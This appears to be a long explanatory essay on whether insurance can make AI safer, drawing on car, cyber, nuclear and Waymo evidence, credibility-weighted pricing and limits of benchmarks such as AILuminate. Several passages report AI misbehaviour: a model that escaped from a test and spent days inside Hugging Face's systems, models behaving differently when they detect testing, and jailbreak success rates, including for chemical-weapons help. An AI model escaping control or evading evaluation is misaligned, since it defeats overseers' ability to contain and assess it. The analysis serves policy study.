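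Start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers have more practice at thinking about rare disasters. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. But overconfident companies are the least likely to buy insurance, which is one reason Trout wants the law to require it. Insurers can be short-sighted too, since an underwriter can sell cheap policies this year and leave the losses to a successor.

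These distortions are worst for rare disasters that harm outsiders. Trout finds much less room for insurers to improve the safety of ordinary products, because companies that sell bad products already lose customers. So insurers could do the most good where they are least willing to sell cover. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and CSIS describes insurers as now regulating AI "by withdrawal", excluding it instead of setting standards for it. In the model, an exclusion removes both the moral hazard and the insurer's safety efforts, and leaves the original distortions unchanged.

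Crash tests deal mostly with harm to carmakers' own customers, where Trout expects liability insurance to make little difference. But the tests gave buyers trustworthy information that carmakers could not credibly supply about their own cars. Providing such information is one of the few things Trout thinks insurers do well for ordinary products.

### Evidence from drivers, fuel tanks and oil wells

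The best-known evidence of harm comes from car insurance. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied road deaths in all 50 US states and Washington, D.C., between 1970 and 1998, when many states were making insurance compulsory. They found that road deaths rose as more drivers became insured. Trout calls this strong evidence of moral hazard. The finding is a problem for proposals to make AI insurance compulsory, because the newly insured drivers were largely people who had not bought cover by choice.

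Closer supervision can reduce the problem. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a programme in which a US car insurer tracked how people drove in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became 30% safer than they had been before. Everyone in the study had insurance, so it shows that an insurer can achieve a larger R by watching its customers, but not whether R was larger than M. The tracking was also voluntary, and the drivers who most needed it were the least likely to agree to it.

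A study of underground fuel tanks has a similar limitation. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied what happened after Michigan closed a public fund that had paid to clean up leaks. Tank owners then had to buy cover from private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likely to leak. Owners closed or replaced many of those tanks, and the number of leaks fell by more than 20%. The study compares private insurance with a public scheme that did not price by risk. It is good evidence that prices can make companies more careful, but it doesn't show that those companies were more careful than they would have been without cover.

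Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas producers in Texas comes closer to answering that question. Small producers could do expensive damage and then go bankrupt, leaving others to pay. When Texas began to require financial cover against this, small producers did less environmental damage, though part of the improvement came from producing less oil and gas rather than from taking more care. Compulsory cover seems to work for companies that really are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay for the damage they cause.

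Results for everyday pollution are weaker. Trout cites one study in which firms' environmental performance got worse after they bought insurance, and another, from China, which found at best a small improvement. Trout concludes that insurance tends to reduce catastrophic pollution but may worsen the frequent, minor kind. The fuel tanks are a doubtful example of a catastrophe, however, because Trout elsewhere reserves that word for accidents that cost more than $100 million, and a leak at a petrol station costs far less.

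Trout's other historical example is the factory. In the 1910s, US states began to make employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers. Trout writes that improvements in technology and safety practices then halved the injury rate between 1926 and 1945. Ben-Shahar and Logue write that injuries fell more where insurers adjusted an employer's premium to its own accident record, especially at larger firms. This difference is more persuasive evidence of insurers' effect than the fall in the overall rate, which had many causes, as did the century's fall in road deaths.

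### Cyber insurance

None of these industries is much like AI. Cyber insurance, which covers companies against hacking and data leaks, is the closest recent precedent, because insurers faced a new, fast-changing technology and did not understand their customers' systems.

The market for cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law, the first state law in the US to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. People who learned of a theft could sue, and companies wanted insurance to cover the cost. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 estimate that a company with a data breach spent an average of $1.07 million on lawyers and $170,000 on notifying people.

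Many officials came to expect this market to help prevent losses as well as compensate for them. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to make it grow. Officials hoped insurers would learn from their claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them, much as fire insurers had encouraged sprinklers. Insurers could also change their requirements at each annual renewal, while a new regulation might take many years to pass. Supporters of AI insurance now make nearly the same argument.

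The market for cyber insurance grew, but it has a poor record of improving security, which Schwarcz and Wolff blame partly on a lack of data. The law required companies to report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks, which few companies wanted to publicise. What insurers learned from their own claims went out of date as attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, insurers received a huge and unexpected wave of claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Insurers then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

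Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied mainly on long questionnaires, but a company can answer one truthfully and still be easy to attack. For example, it may use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. A thorough inspection might find those accounts. But Schwarcz and Wolff point out that brokers and customers dislike intrusive inspections, and an insurer that demands one may lose the sale to a competitor that doesn't. Premiums therefore depend mostly on a company's revenue and industry, and give it no reason to spend more on security.

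Here, competition discourages insurers from even finding out whether a customer has become safer, whereas in the case of the engineer's visit, the insurer could see the improvement but could not keep the benefit.

### Less liability without less harm

Liability insurers pay only when someone successfully holds their customer responsible for harm. They can therefore save money by preventing the harm or by making it harder to prove, and the second is sometimes cheaper.

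The lawyers that cyber insurers supply after an attack have sometimes made it harder to learn from the attack. US courts often let a company keep communications with its lawyers secret, so a lawyer who oversees the investigation can limit what opponents in a lawsuit see. Schwarcz and Wolff write that these lawyers sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards the company had. Trout agrees, and adds that some have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that hired them. The company avoids creating evidence of its own negligence, but it may never find out how the attackers got in. The insurer also loses, because its claims records no longer show which defences failed.

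Something similar could easily happen with AI. Suppose the retailer's AI agent sends the supplier's payment to a stranger, and the insurer's lawyer advises against writing down why. Having no written explanation may help the retailer if the supplier sues. But the developer may never hear about the mistake, and the agent could repeat it at every other business that uses it.

The problem also occurs outside computing. Trout cites Shauhin Talesh's research on employers' insurance against discrimination claims, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits and did much less to promote a fair workplace. Trout calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. In the model, this corresponds to an insurer that works hard and cuts its costs but has an R of almost zero.

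### Have cyber insurers learned?

Trout replies that the sceptics' picture is out of date. Insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire, and they get some of their information from the large cloud companies that host those systems. They have also agreed on some measures that customers must adopt, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, goes further and credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard, but offers no evidence to separate their influence from the other reasons companies adopted it. Riedenstein suggests that insurers' present nervousness about AI could have a similar effect.

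Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers know which of the security measures they require work best, or can check that customers set them up properly and keep them running. Continuous scanning partly helps with the checking. Partway through the policy year, it can find a weakness that a company forgot or preferred not to mention.

Both sides mostly describe what insurers do. Comparing attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured companies would provide stronger evidence, but neither Trout nor Schwarcz and Wolff base their case on such a comparison. The sceptics have a strong case about prices, since insurers cannot reward security through premiums that don't depend on it. Their case is weaker if they mean that insurers achieved nothing, because requiring multi-factor authentication could prevent attacks even when the premium stays the same.

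### Why a profitable insurer may not make anyone safer

Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable and that insurers have kept its loss ratio under control (claims paid divided by premiums earned). This is weak evidence of better security, because insurers can raise premiums when attacks increase. Suppose the 1,000 firms pay $1.5 million in premiums and their insurer pays out $1 million in claims, for a loss ratio of 67%. Then attacks become twice as common. The insurer pays $2 million in claims that year and doubles its premiums to $3 million. The next year its loss ratio is back to 67%, and it has $1 million left for expenses and profit, up from $500,000, even though its customers are suffering twice as many attacks as before.

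An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by refusing to cover a kind of loss, which the customer then bears, or by helping customers defeat lawsuits. The sharp rise in premiums after 2020 would have improved loss ratios whether or not customers' security improved.

Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers may even benefit from danger, because the ransoms they pay help hackers fund more attacks, which makes more companies want insurance. But each insurer still loses money when its own customers are attacked, so insurers would probably have to act together to profit this way. Trout notes that other scholars dispute the theory and cites Abraham and Schwarcz, who are not optimistic about insurance themselves.

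Trout argues that insurers can price a risk about right overall from crude facts such as a company's size and industry, and that even a crude premium discourages companies from doing too much of a risky activity. A developer that deploys its models more widely would pay more, which might slow it down a little, as compulsory cover did with the small oil producers in Texas. Trout does not claim that good loss ratios prove better security.

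This only works if the premium changes with the risky activity. If an insurer bases a retailer's premium on revenue, the premium stays the same when the retailer lets an AI agent handle its payments, even if the agent is unreliable. For a frontier developer, whose business is AI, revenue is a better guide to how much risk it creates. But a developer can also cause harm with an unreleased model that earns nothing. Trout's own example of an AI catastrophe is a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes.

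Schwarcz, Wolff and Trout all want governments to make companies disclose more, and they welcome California's 2025 law requiring large AI developers to report on their safeguards. Trout would also make developers liable for certain catastrophes even if they were not negligent. Insurers would then gain less from hiding evidence of carelessness and relatively more from preventing the accident. Schwarcz and Wolff put more emphasis on advance regulation, including mandatory audits and reports of harm. They think governments relied on cyber insurers for too long. Congress did not pass a general requirement to report attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.

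## Can insurers price AI risk when data are scarce and models keep changing?

An insurer can charge less for a safer AI system only if it can tell that the system is safer. It can look at its customers' claims, but when there are few, it can't tell whether the system is safe or the customers have been lucky. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, therefore give each group of customers' own claims record a weight, which they call its credibility. The weight ranges from zero, where the insurer ignores the group's record and charges the average for similar groups, to one, where it relies on the group's record alone.

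### How many claims are enough?

Under the classical standard, a record earns full weight when it has a 90% chance of coming within 5% of the true claim frequency. If claims are independent and the insurer expects n of them, the actual number will be within 1.645 × √n of that figure nine times out of ten. The insurer therefore needs

1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n

which gives n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. With fewer claims than that, the weight Z is

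Z = √(n ÷ 1,082)

and the insurer estimates the group's claim rate as

Z × (the group's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average rate for similar groups)

Suppose the owners of one car design make 300 claims a year, and the carmaker sells it unchanged for five years. That produces 1,500 claims, enough for an insurer to give them full weight. If businesses that use an AI model make 50 claims a year, but its developer replaces it after six months, the insurer has only 25 claims and gives them a weight of about 15%.

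With so little weight on a model's own claims record, insurers would give almost no discount for safety. Suppose businesses that use AI have, on average, the same 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000 as in the earlier example, so the insurer expects to pay $1,000 a year for each. If customers of this model have made claims at half that rate, the insurer lowers its estimate for them to about $924, rather than $500. Even if the developer had halved the danger, each customer would save only about $76 a year. At 50 claims a year, it would take more than 21 years for the model's record to get full weight.

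The figure of 1,082 covers only how often claims happen, not what they cost. To account for varying costs, the insurer needs 1,082 × (1 + V²) claims, where V is the standard deviation of the cost of a claim divided by its average. When V is 3, the insurer needs 10,820 claims. The calculation also assumes that claims are independent. An insurer learns little more about how often faulty updates occur from a thousand claims caused by one such update than from a single claim.

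### Claims that arrive after the model has gone

IIHS's rating for the Chevrolet Blazer applied to ten years of production. AI models are replaced much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, followed it with GPT-5.1 in November, and withdrew GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. Businesses with their own products built on GPT-5 could keep using it for longer, which gives their insurers a little more time to learn about the model.

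Liability claims can also take years to arrive. Trout gives the extreme example of asbestos. Workers breathed it in during the 1950s and 1960s and sued decades later, when raising an employer's premium could no longer prevent the exposure. AI claims may come much sooner, but a lawsuit that reaches the insurer after two years is too late to affect the premium for covering a model that lasted six months.

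The risk can change even when the model doesn't. The time attackers take to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026, according to an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS. A company that keeps running the same AI system on the same software may therefore be in more danger than its past insurance claims suggest.

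### What loss data exist?

The best-known figure on AI losses is a 978% rise in US lawsuits involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) between 2021 and 2025. It comes from Testudo, a start-up that launched its own AI insurance in January 2026 and benefits when businesses worry about being sued. The figure is cumulative, adding each year's lawsuits to all earlier ones, so it could not have fallen. It also starts in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, when there were presumably few such lawsuits.

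CSIS gives two other counts. Wolfe Research, an investment research firm, estimates that consumers brought about 800 AI-related lawsuits against US businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year. Stanford's AI Index lists 362 AI incidents for 2025, up 55%. Even if all those incidents were of one kind, an insurer would need about three years' worth to reach 1,082.

None of these counts includes exposure, which for AI would mean how many businesses use it and how much they use it. If lawsuits double while use of AI triples, a given amount of AI use has become less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

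The size of a typical loss is no clearer. CSIS lists four examples:

| Case | Amount |
|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | 812 Canadian dollars |
| A fake video of executives at the engineering firm Arup | $25 million |
| A defamation claim over Google's AI summaries | $110 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |

CSIS attributes all four cases to the same failure, an AI system confidently producing false content, and concludes that a premium based on such a range is a guess. But Arup was defrauded, Anthropic settled a copyright dispute, and the $110 million is the amount demanded from Google, not an amount it has paid. An insurer would price these as separate risks, each with a narrower range but even fewer cases to learn from.

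Insurers' own claims should be a better source of data. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims. But insurers often don't know which customers use AI. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants. It found that their answers mostly rested on "views and opinions rather than data" and that insurers collected little information about AI use when they sold a policy. If the retailer's AI agent pays the wrong account, the retailer's insurer may record the loss as an ordinary payment error.

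Sometimes nobody outside the AI company can tell that AI contributed to a loss. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a hacker who uses AI to find a weakness in a company's software and write the code to exploit it. The company and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. In a similar case, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026 that an intruder had spent days inside its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its own models, which had escaped from a test. If OpenAI had not said so, an insurer might have recorded the incident as ordinary hacking.

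Even with full records, it can be unclear which losses to count as AI losses. Suppose an AI agent proposes a payment to the wrong account and a tired employee approves it. Both errors contributed to the loss, so two insurers could reasonably classify it differently.

### Driverless cars, where the data are good

Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for driverless cars, because crashes are public, physical and frequent enough to build models from. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare liability claims against its cars with claims against human drivers. Waymo (2024) reports that the data on human drivers covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

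Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. That is 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in the same areas would have had. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving the newest cars, which have driver-assistance systems.

Eleven claims are enough to show that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. But eleven claims are far too few to set an exact price, since the classical rule gives them a weight of only 10%. With only two injury claims, the true injury rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the observed rate to more than three times as high, though even the top of that range is well below the human rate.

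Later studies cover more miles but count crashes rather than insurance claims. In July 2026, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police (Safe Home Alabama, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). By September, Waymo had reached 271 million miles and calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026).

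NAMIC, an association of mutual insurers, says insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they can price automated miles differently from human-driven ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) shows why such a large record may not be enough. Jang took 648 Waymo crashes from reports that the federal regulator requires, and estimated the mileage from Waymo's published totals. The paper then calculates how much weight to give each city's record, based on how far the cars drove and how much the cities differ.

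| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's own record | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 46% | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 39% | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 32% | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 12% | 6.12 |

Austin's crash rate was the highest by a wide margin, but its estimate is almost the same as those for San Francisco and Los Angeles, because an insurer can't yet rule out bad luck. (These rates are much higher than those in the Swiss Re study because many reported crashes never lead to a claim against Waymo.)

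Predicting the crash rate in a new city is harder still. For Miami, Jang's model gives a 95% range of 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, so the top is about 250 times the bottom. The model's central estimates for three new cities also call for caution, because they are well below the rate in any of the four cities where Waymo's cars had driven.

All this concerns one company whose cars do one job. Even so, Jang notes that each software release changes the risk, and found three versions in less than a year of crash reports. General-purpose AI has no common unit like the mile, because drafting a contract and paying a supplier carry different risks. An insurer could choose a unit for a single use, such as the number of payments. It could ask the retailer how many payments its agent makes and record how many go wrong. The insurer would then have a proper failure rate for payment agents,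 but no information about the risk of legal drafting.

### Satellites and reactors

Weil replies that insurers have never waited for historical data. They covered satellite launches before any satellite had been lost and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. An insurer only needs a price at which it is willing to sell coverage, and it can set that price high when there is little evidence.

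Trout has the most striking evidence for this view. A 1981 study worked backwards from nuclear premiums and found that insurers seemed to expect serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years, or once every four years in a fleet of 100 reactors. A government-commissioned report from 1975 had put it at once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once every 200 years for the same fleet. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer.

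This success may owe more to caution than to knowledge. Premiums include expenses, profit and an extra charge for uncertainty, so an accident frequency worked out from premiums can be higher than the one insurers actually believed. An insurer that charges a lot whenever it is unsure will look wise after an accident. The 1981 study also appeared two years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Trout says insurers' pricing was accurate at least as early as the 1970s, but if the study's premiums date from after the accident, insurers knew about an event that had not yet happened when the 1975 report came out.

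Insurers have also badly underpriced other disasters, as Trout's own review shows. Before September 11, 2001, they usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. In the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for pandemics, but insurers that covered businesses' lost income had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have thought of, even without much data, but fail when the danger has not occurred to them. If so, they might manage an AI-assisted cyberattack, which many people have warned about, better than a failure nobody has described yet.

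Insurers could also inspect each nuclear site and adjust its premium, and a reactor changes little between inspections. Nuclear insurance is therefore good evidence that insurers can price a rare risk, but weaker evidence that they can keep up with one that changes every few months.

Estimated prices for AI catastrophe cover suggest how much insurers charge for uncertainty. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a frontier developer could perhaps buy a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Ignoring expenses and profit, that premium would match expected claims if the insurer expected to pay the full limit once every 10 to 17 years. If the insurer thinks such a loss is much less likely, most of the premium is a charge for uncertainty. Weil welcomes this charge as a tax on opacity, because a developer could lower it by making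 its systems easier to assess. That would work only if the insurer could interpret what the developer showed it.

### Can testing replace a loss history?

Trout calls the complaint about missing data distracting and misleading. Every new risk lacks historical data, and AI is easier to study than a nuclear reactor, which nobody can safely melt down as a test. Testers can attack an AI system quite cheaply to see how it fails, a practice called red-teaming. Insurers also already know what some consequences cost, such as a lawsuit over intellectual property.

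Testing helps most when models keep changing, because an insurer can run the same test on a new model the day it comes out. Suppose the insurer gives the retailer's payment agent 10,000 simulated payments and every one reaches the right account. The insurer can then be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the retailer makes 50,000 payments a year, that still allows up to 15 mistakes. To rule out more than one mistake a year, the insurer would need about 150,000 simulated payments without an error. A computer could run that many, but somebody must first design them to resemble real payments.

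Not every error leads to a claim, because some suppliers will return the money and the retailer's bank may stop other payments. An insurer needs real claims to learn what share of errors turn into losses. That share may stay roughly the same when the model changes, so old claims could still be somewhat useful. The insurer also needs evidence that the test resembles real use.

Insurers may not get to test the most capable models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions, and public tests that have become too easy, leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Insurers that cover developers could demand access as a condition of the policy, but insurers that cover businesses hackers might attack with such a model have no contract with its developer that would let them do the same.

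### Repricing when the model changes

To deal with changing models, Weil proposes insuring the developer instead of the model. Commercial liability policies usually last one year and cover everything the company does. Workers' compensation insurers base the premium on an employer's expected payroll, then correct it at the end of the year. An AI insurer could handle ordinary updates through its usual monitoring and reassess the developer after a major change. Weil's examples are training a new frontier model, releasing a model's weights (the numbers that allow anyone to run it) and finding abilities the insurer had not evaluated.

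This arrangement makes better use of past claims. If a developer's customers make 50 claims a year for five years, the insurer has 250 claims, and counting them all equally raises their weight from 15% to 48%. Counting them equally is reasonable if a company's safety depends mostly on lasting habits, such as how carefully it tests and how quickly it fixes faults, but less reasonable if each model fails in its own way. Jang's study gives some reason to worry, since it estimates larger differences between versions of Waymo's software than between cities. But Jang estimated the mileage by city, so the differences between versions may partly reflect which version did most of the driving.

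An insurer that can reprice a policy still has to work out what the new premium should be. Judging whether a model's new abilities go beyond what the insurer evaluated is much harder than checking a payroll at the end of the year. The developer will usually know first, and it has a reason to call a change minor if a major one would raise its premium. An insurer could deal with this by naming measurable triggers for repricing, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

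Weil's proposal concerns developers. The retailer's insurer would have a harder time learning of model changes, because the firm that sold the payment agent could replace the model inside it without telling the retailer. An insurance policy could require the retailer to get its suppliers to agree to tell it about such changes, but a small retailer might struggle to persuade a large software company.

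### Could a crude price still do some good?

Trout's argument for crude premiums doesn't require insurers to tell safe models from dangerous ones. Suppose two developers each have 100 million users, and an insurer charges both 10 cents a user, or $10 million a year. If one doubles its users, its premium rises to $20 million, but if the other halves the danger to each user, its premium stays the same.

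Credibility theory gives this argument some support. An insurer that pooled claims from every model could reach the 1,082-claim threshold long before any single model did, so its average price could be sound while its prices for individual models were still guesses. Even the average would take a long time to stabilize if a few huge losses dominated it.

Trout cites the cyberattacks of 2017 as evidence that insurers can get the average right. WannaCry caused about $60 million in insured losses and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. But Trout also says that paying out less than 40% of premiums suggests overpricing. By that measure, the 2017 results show that cyber insurers charged enough to survive a bad year, but not that they judged the risk accurately.

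Overpricing would slow the AI industry more than the risk justified, though Trout, who thinks developers are racing too fast, might accept that. A flat price per user also invites adverse selection if insurance is voluntary, and the premium is the same for a user who wants recipes as for one who lets an agent run a warehouse. An insurer could set a different rate for each use if it knew what customers were using the model for.

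### Could insurers learn from incident reports?

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to do so, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that also allows 72 hours, CSIS reports.

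These reports could warn insurers about dangers they had not considered, and Trout thinks overlooking such dangers is insurers' worst failing. The reports will be much less useful for setting ordinary premiums. The laws require only frontier developers to report, and only critical incidents, so the retailer would not have to report a misdirected payment. If the laws work well, there will also be very few reports. Insurers can learn from them only if the governments that receive them share enough detail.

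CSIS proposes a broader federal database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Reporting would be voluntary for routine incidents and compulsory for severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The voluntary part would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because it removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment. NIST could start the voluntary part without a new law, but the compulsory part would probably need one. A draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 also includes incident reporting.

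The idea has support from both sides of the dispute. A July 2026 report by 37 authors, some from AI developers and insurers, recommends a voluntary database, while Schwarcz and Wolff want compulsory reporting.

Incident reports alone won't let actuaries estimate how often AI fails, although CSIS expects that they can begin to do so once reports accumulate by industry and use. Fifty reports from hospitals could mean that AI is dangerous there, or that hospitals use it heavily and report conscientiously. CSIS also argues that AI incidents are safer to publish than software flaws, since knowing that a system invented a medical code doesn't help an attacker. That is true of accidents, but a report explaining how someone tricked a payment agent into sending money abroad could help others do the same.

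To be useful for pricing, each report would have to give the model and version, the task and the cost of the loss. Pricing would also require data on exposure, meaning how much each system is used. Insurers are the obvious candidates to collect this information. Two consortia already pool data on some cyber losses, and insurers could ask every business customer which AI systems it uses and how often, much as car insurers record which car they insure.

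## Can general-purpose AI be given a standard safety test?

A crash test is informative for four reasons. It recreates a kind of crash that kills people, IIHS can repeat it under almost the same conditions, the dummy's sensors measure forces that cause injury, and the tested car is identical to those that dealers sell. Tests of general-purpose AI fall short on all four, though by much less when a test covers one product doing one job.

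### Which hazard should the test recreate?

IIHS chose to test small overlap crashes because drivers of cars with good ratings were still dying in them. AI testers have few comparable records of real-world harm, so they usually start from a list of harms that experts consider important.

AILuminate is a prominent safety benchmark, or standard set of test questions, from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium whose members include many technology companies. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which sends a chatbot prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm, defamation and privacy. A working group chose the categories by consensus. Each trial is one prompt in English and one reply.

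A chatbot could earn a good grade and still cause expensive harm. AILuminate fails an answer about medicine or money if it lacks a disclaimer, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, but it doesn't test whether medical advice is accurate. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose and adds a disclaimer could therefore pass. None of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories covers a payment to the wrong account. People can use general-purpose AI for almost anything, so every list of hazards will leave some out. The lists for AI agents are still at an early stage. MLCommons has drafted a catalogue of 25 privacy risks from agents and aims to have tests based on it in 2027, according to *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026).

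Deliberate attacks are harder still to standardise because attackers, unlike the obstacles in a crash test, look for a system's weakest part. AILuminate's prompts imitate users with little or moderate knowledge, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted the attack to one model would get many more unsafe answers. In a study they describe, the company PRISM Eval used software that improved its attack prompts step by step, raising their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Attacks that worked on one system often worked less well on others, so a fixed set of attacks could make a model look safe merely because they were developed on a different one.

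MLCommons now has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. It reports that all 39 models it tested did worse when attacked with jailbreaks than on the ordinary safety test.

Even a good score against attacks is hard to turn into an estimate of risk, because nobody knows how many times a real attacker would try. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will succeed. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts that chance at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both of which the company tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once with the first model, and someone who tried ten times would have a 44% chance with the second.

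### Can testers repeat it?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety keeps the speed of its crash tests within 0.6 miles an hour of the target. A test of an AI model is harder to control, because the model can give different replies to the same prompt. Its results also depend on the software around it, which supplies its tools and sets how many attempts it gets.

Researchers often leave these conditions out. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) writes that two papers can report different results for the same model on the same benchmark, and readers often cannot tell why. Ghaderi graded 12 well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their testing. Four papers on tests with fixed questions averaged 0.66, while eight on tests of agents averaged 0.38, and none of those eight fully specified the software environment. One person did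 all the grading, so the exact scores are rough. These omissions matter to insurers because a result is hard to use without its test conditions, just as a crash rating would be if it left out the car's speed.

AILuminate applies the same method to every system, which removes much of this confusion. But its results are uncertain enough that the plausible range for one system can span more than one grade. Its grades are also relative, because MLCommons compares the tested system's share of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system, which combines two of the best-performing small models that anyone can download.

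| Grade | Unacceptable answers | If the reference gives 10 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 30 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | More than 15, up to 30 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 5 to 15 |
| Very good | Less than 0.5 times | Fewer than 5 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% | Fewer than 1 |

So one system with a good grade can fail three times as often as another. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference, a system could drop a grade without changing. Such grades may suit a buyer comparing chatbots, but an insurer needs to know how often a system fails.

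### Does the test measure injury?

Researchers have spent decades working out how much force on a person's chest causes serious injury, so a crash-test dummy's readings can be used to estimate the risk to a person. AILuminate instead evaluates text, using several AI models to judge whether each reply breaks MLCommons' guidelines. People check a small share of these judgments. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the AI judges to miss as few unsafe replies as possible, even though this meant wrongly flagging many safe ones.

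The test counts each reply as either a violation or not, so a reply that endorses a crime counts the same as one that explains how to commit it, though the second could do a victim far more harm. Actual harm also depends on what the user does next. Harm is easier to measure for the retailer's payment agent, because a tester can record how much money went to the wrong place.

### Training to the test

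Carmakers can practise for IIHS's tests, but they can do well only by building a car that withstands the crash. Some neglected the passenger side, but they did make the driver's side stronger. An AI developer that trains a model on a benchmark's questions may get better answers to those questions and no improvement elsewhere. A developer can also do this by accident, if the questions are on the internet and end up in the training data.

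AILuminate therefore has one set of prompts for practice and another that MLCommons keeps hidden. Its rules discourage anything that raises scores without making a system correspondingly safer, such as training it to refuse only the topics in the test. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. Gray Swan keeps its test items private too. As Avijit Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face point out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (2026), outsiders can't easily check whether secret questions are any good.

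Tests also stop being useful when most models do well on them. IIHS's first front test took nearly two decades to reach that point, but AI benchmarks reach it much faster. Stanford AIMS's *JailbreakBench* page already marks that public safety benchmark as saturated. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists 14 evaluations as "legacy", including version 2.1 of a coding test that has since reached version 4.0. Most of these measure ability rather than safety, but they show how quickly testers have to replace their tests. Each replacement makes it harder for an insurer to compare this year's scores with last year's claims.

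### Is the tested system the one in use?

Models can behave differently when they detect a test. Even when they don't, the system a customer uses is rarely the one that was tested. The company deploying a model writes its own instructions, connects the model to company records and payment tools, and may add or remove safety filters. Two retailers using the same model can have agents with very different risks, particularly if only one lets its agent pay new suppliers without approval.

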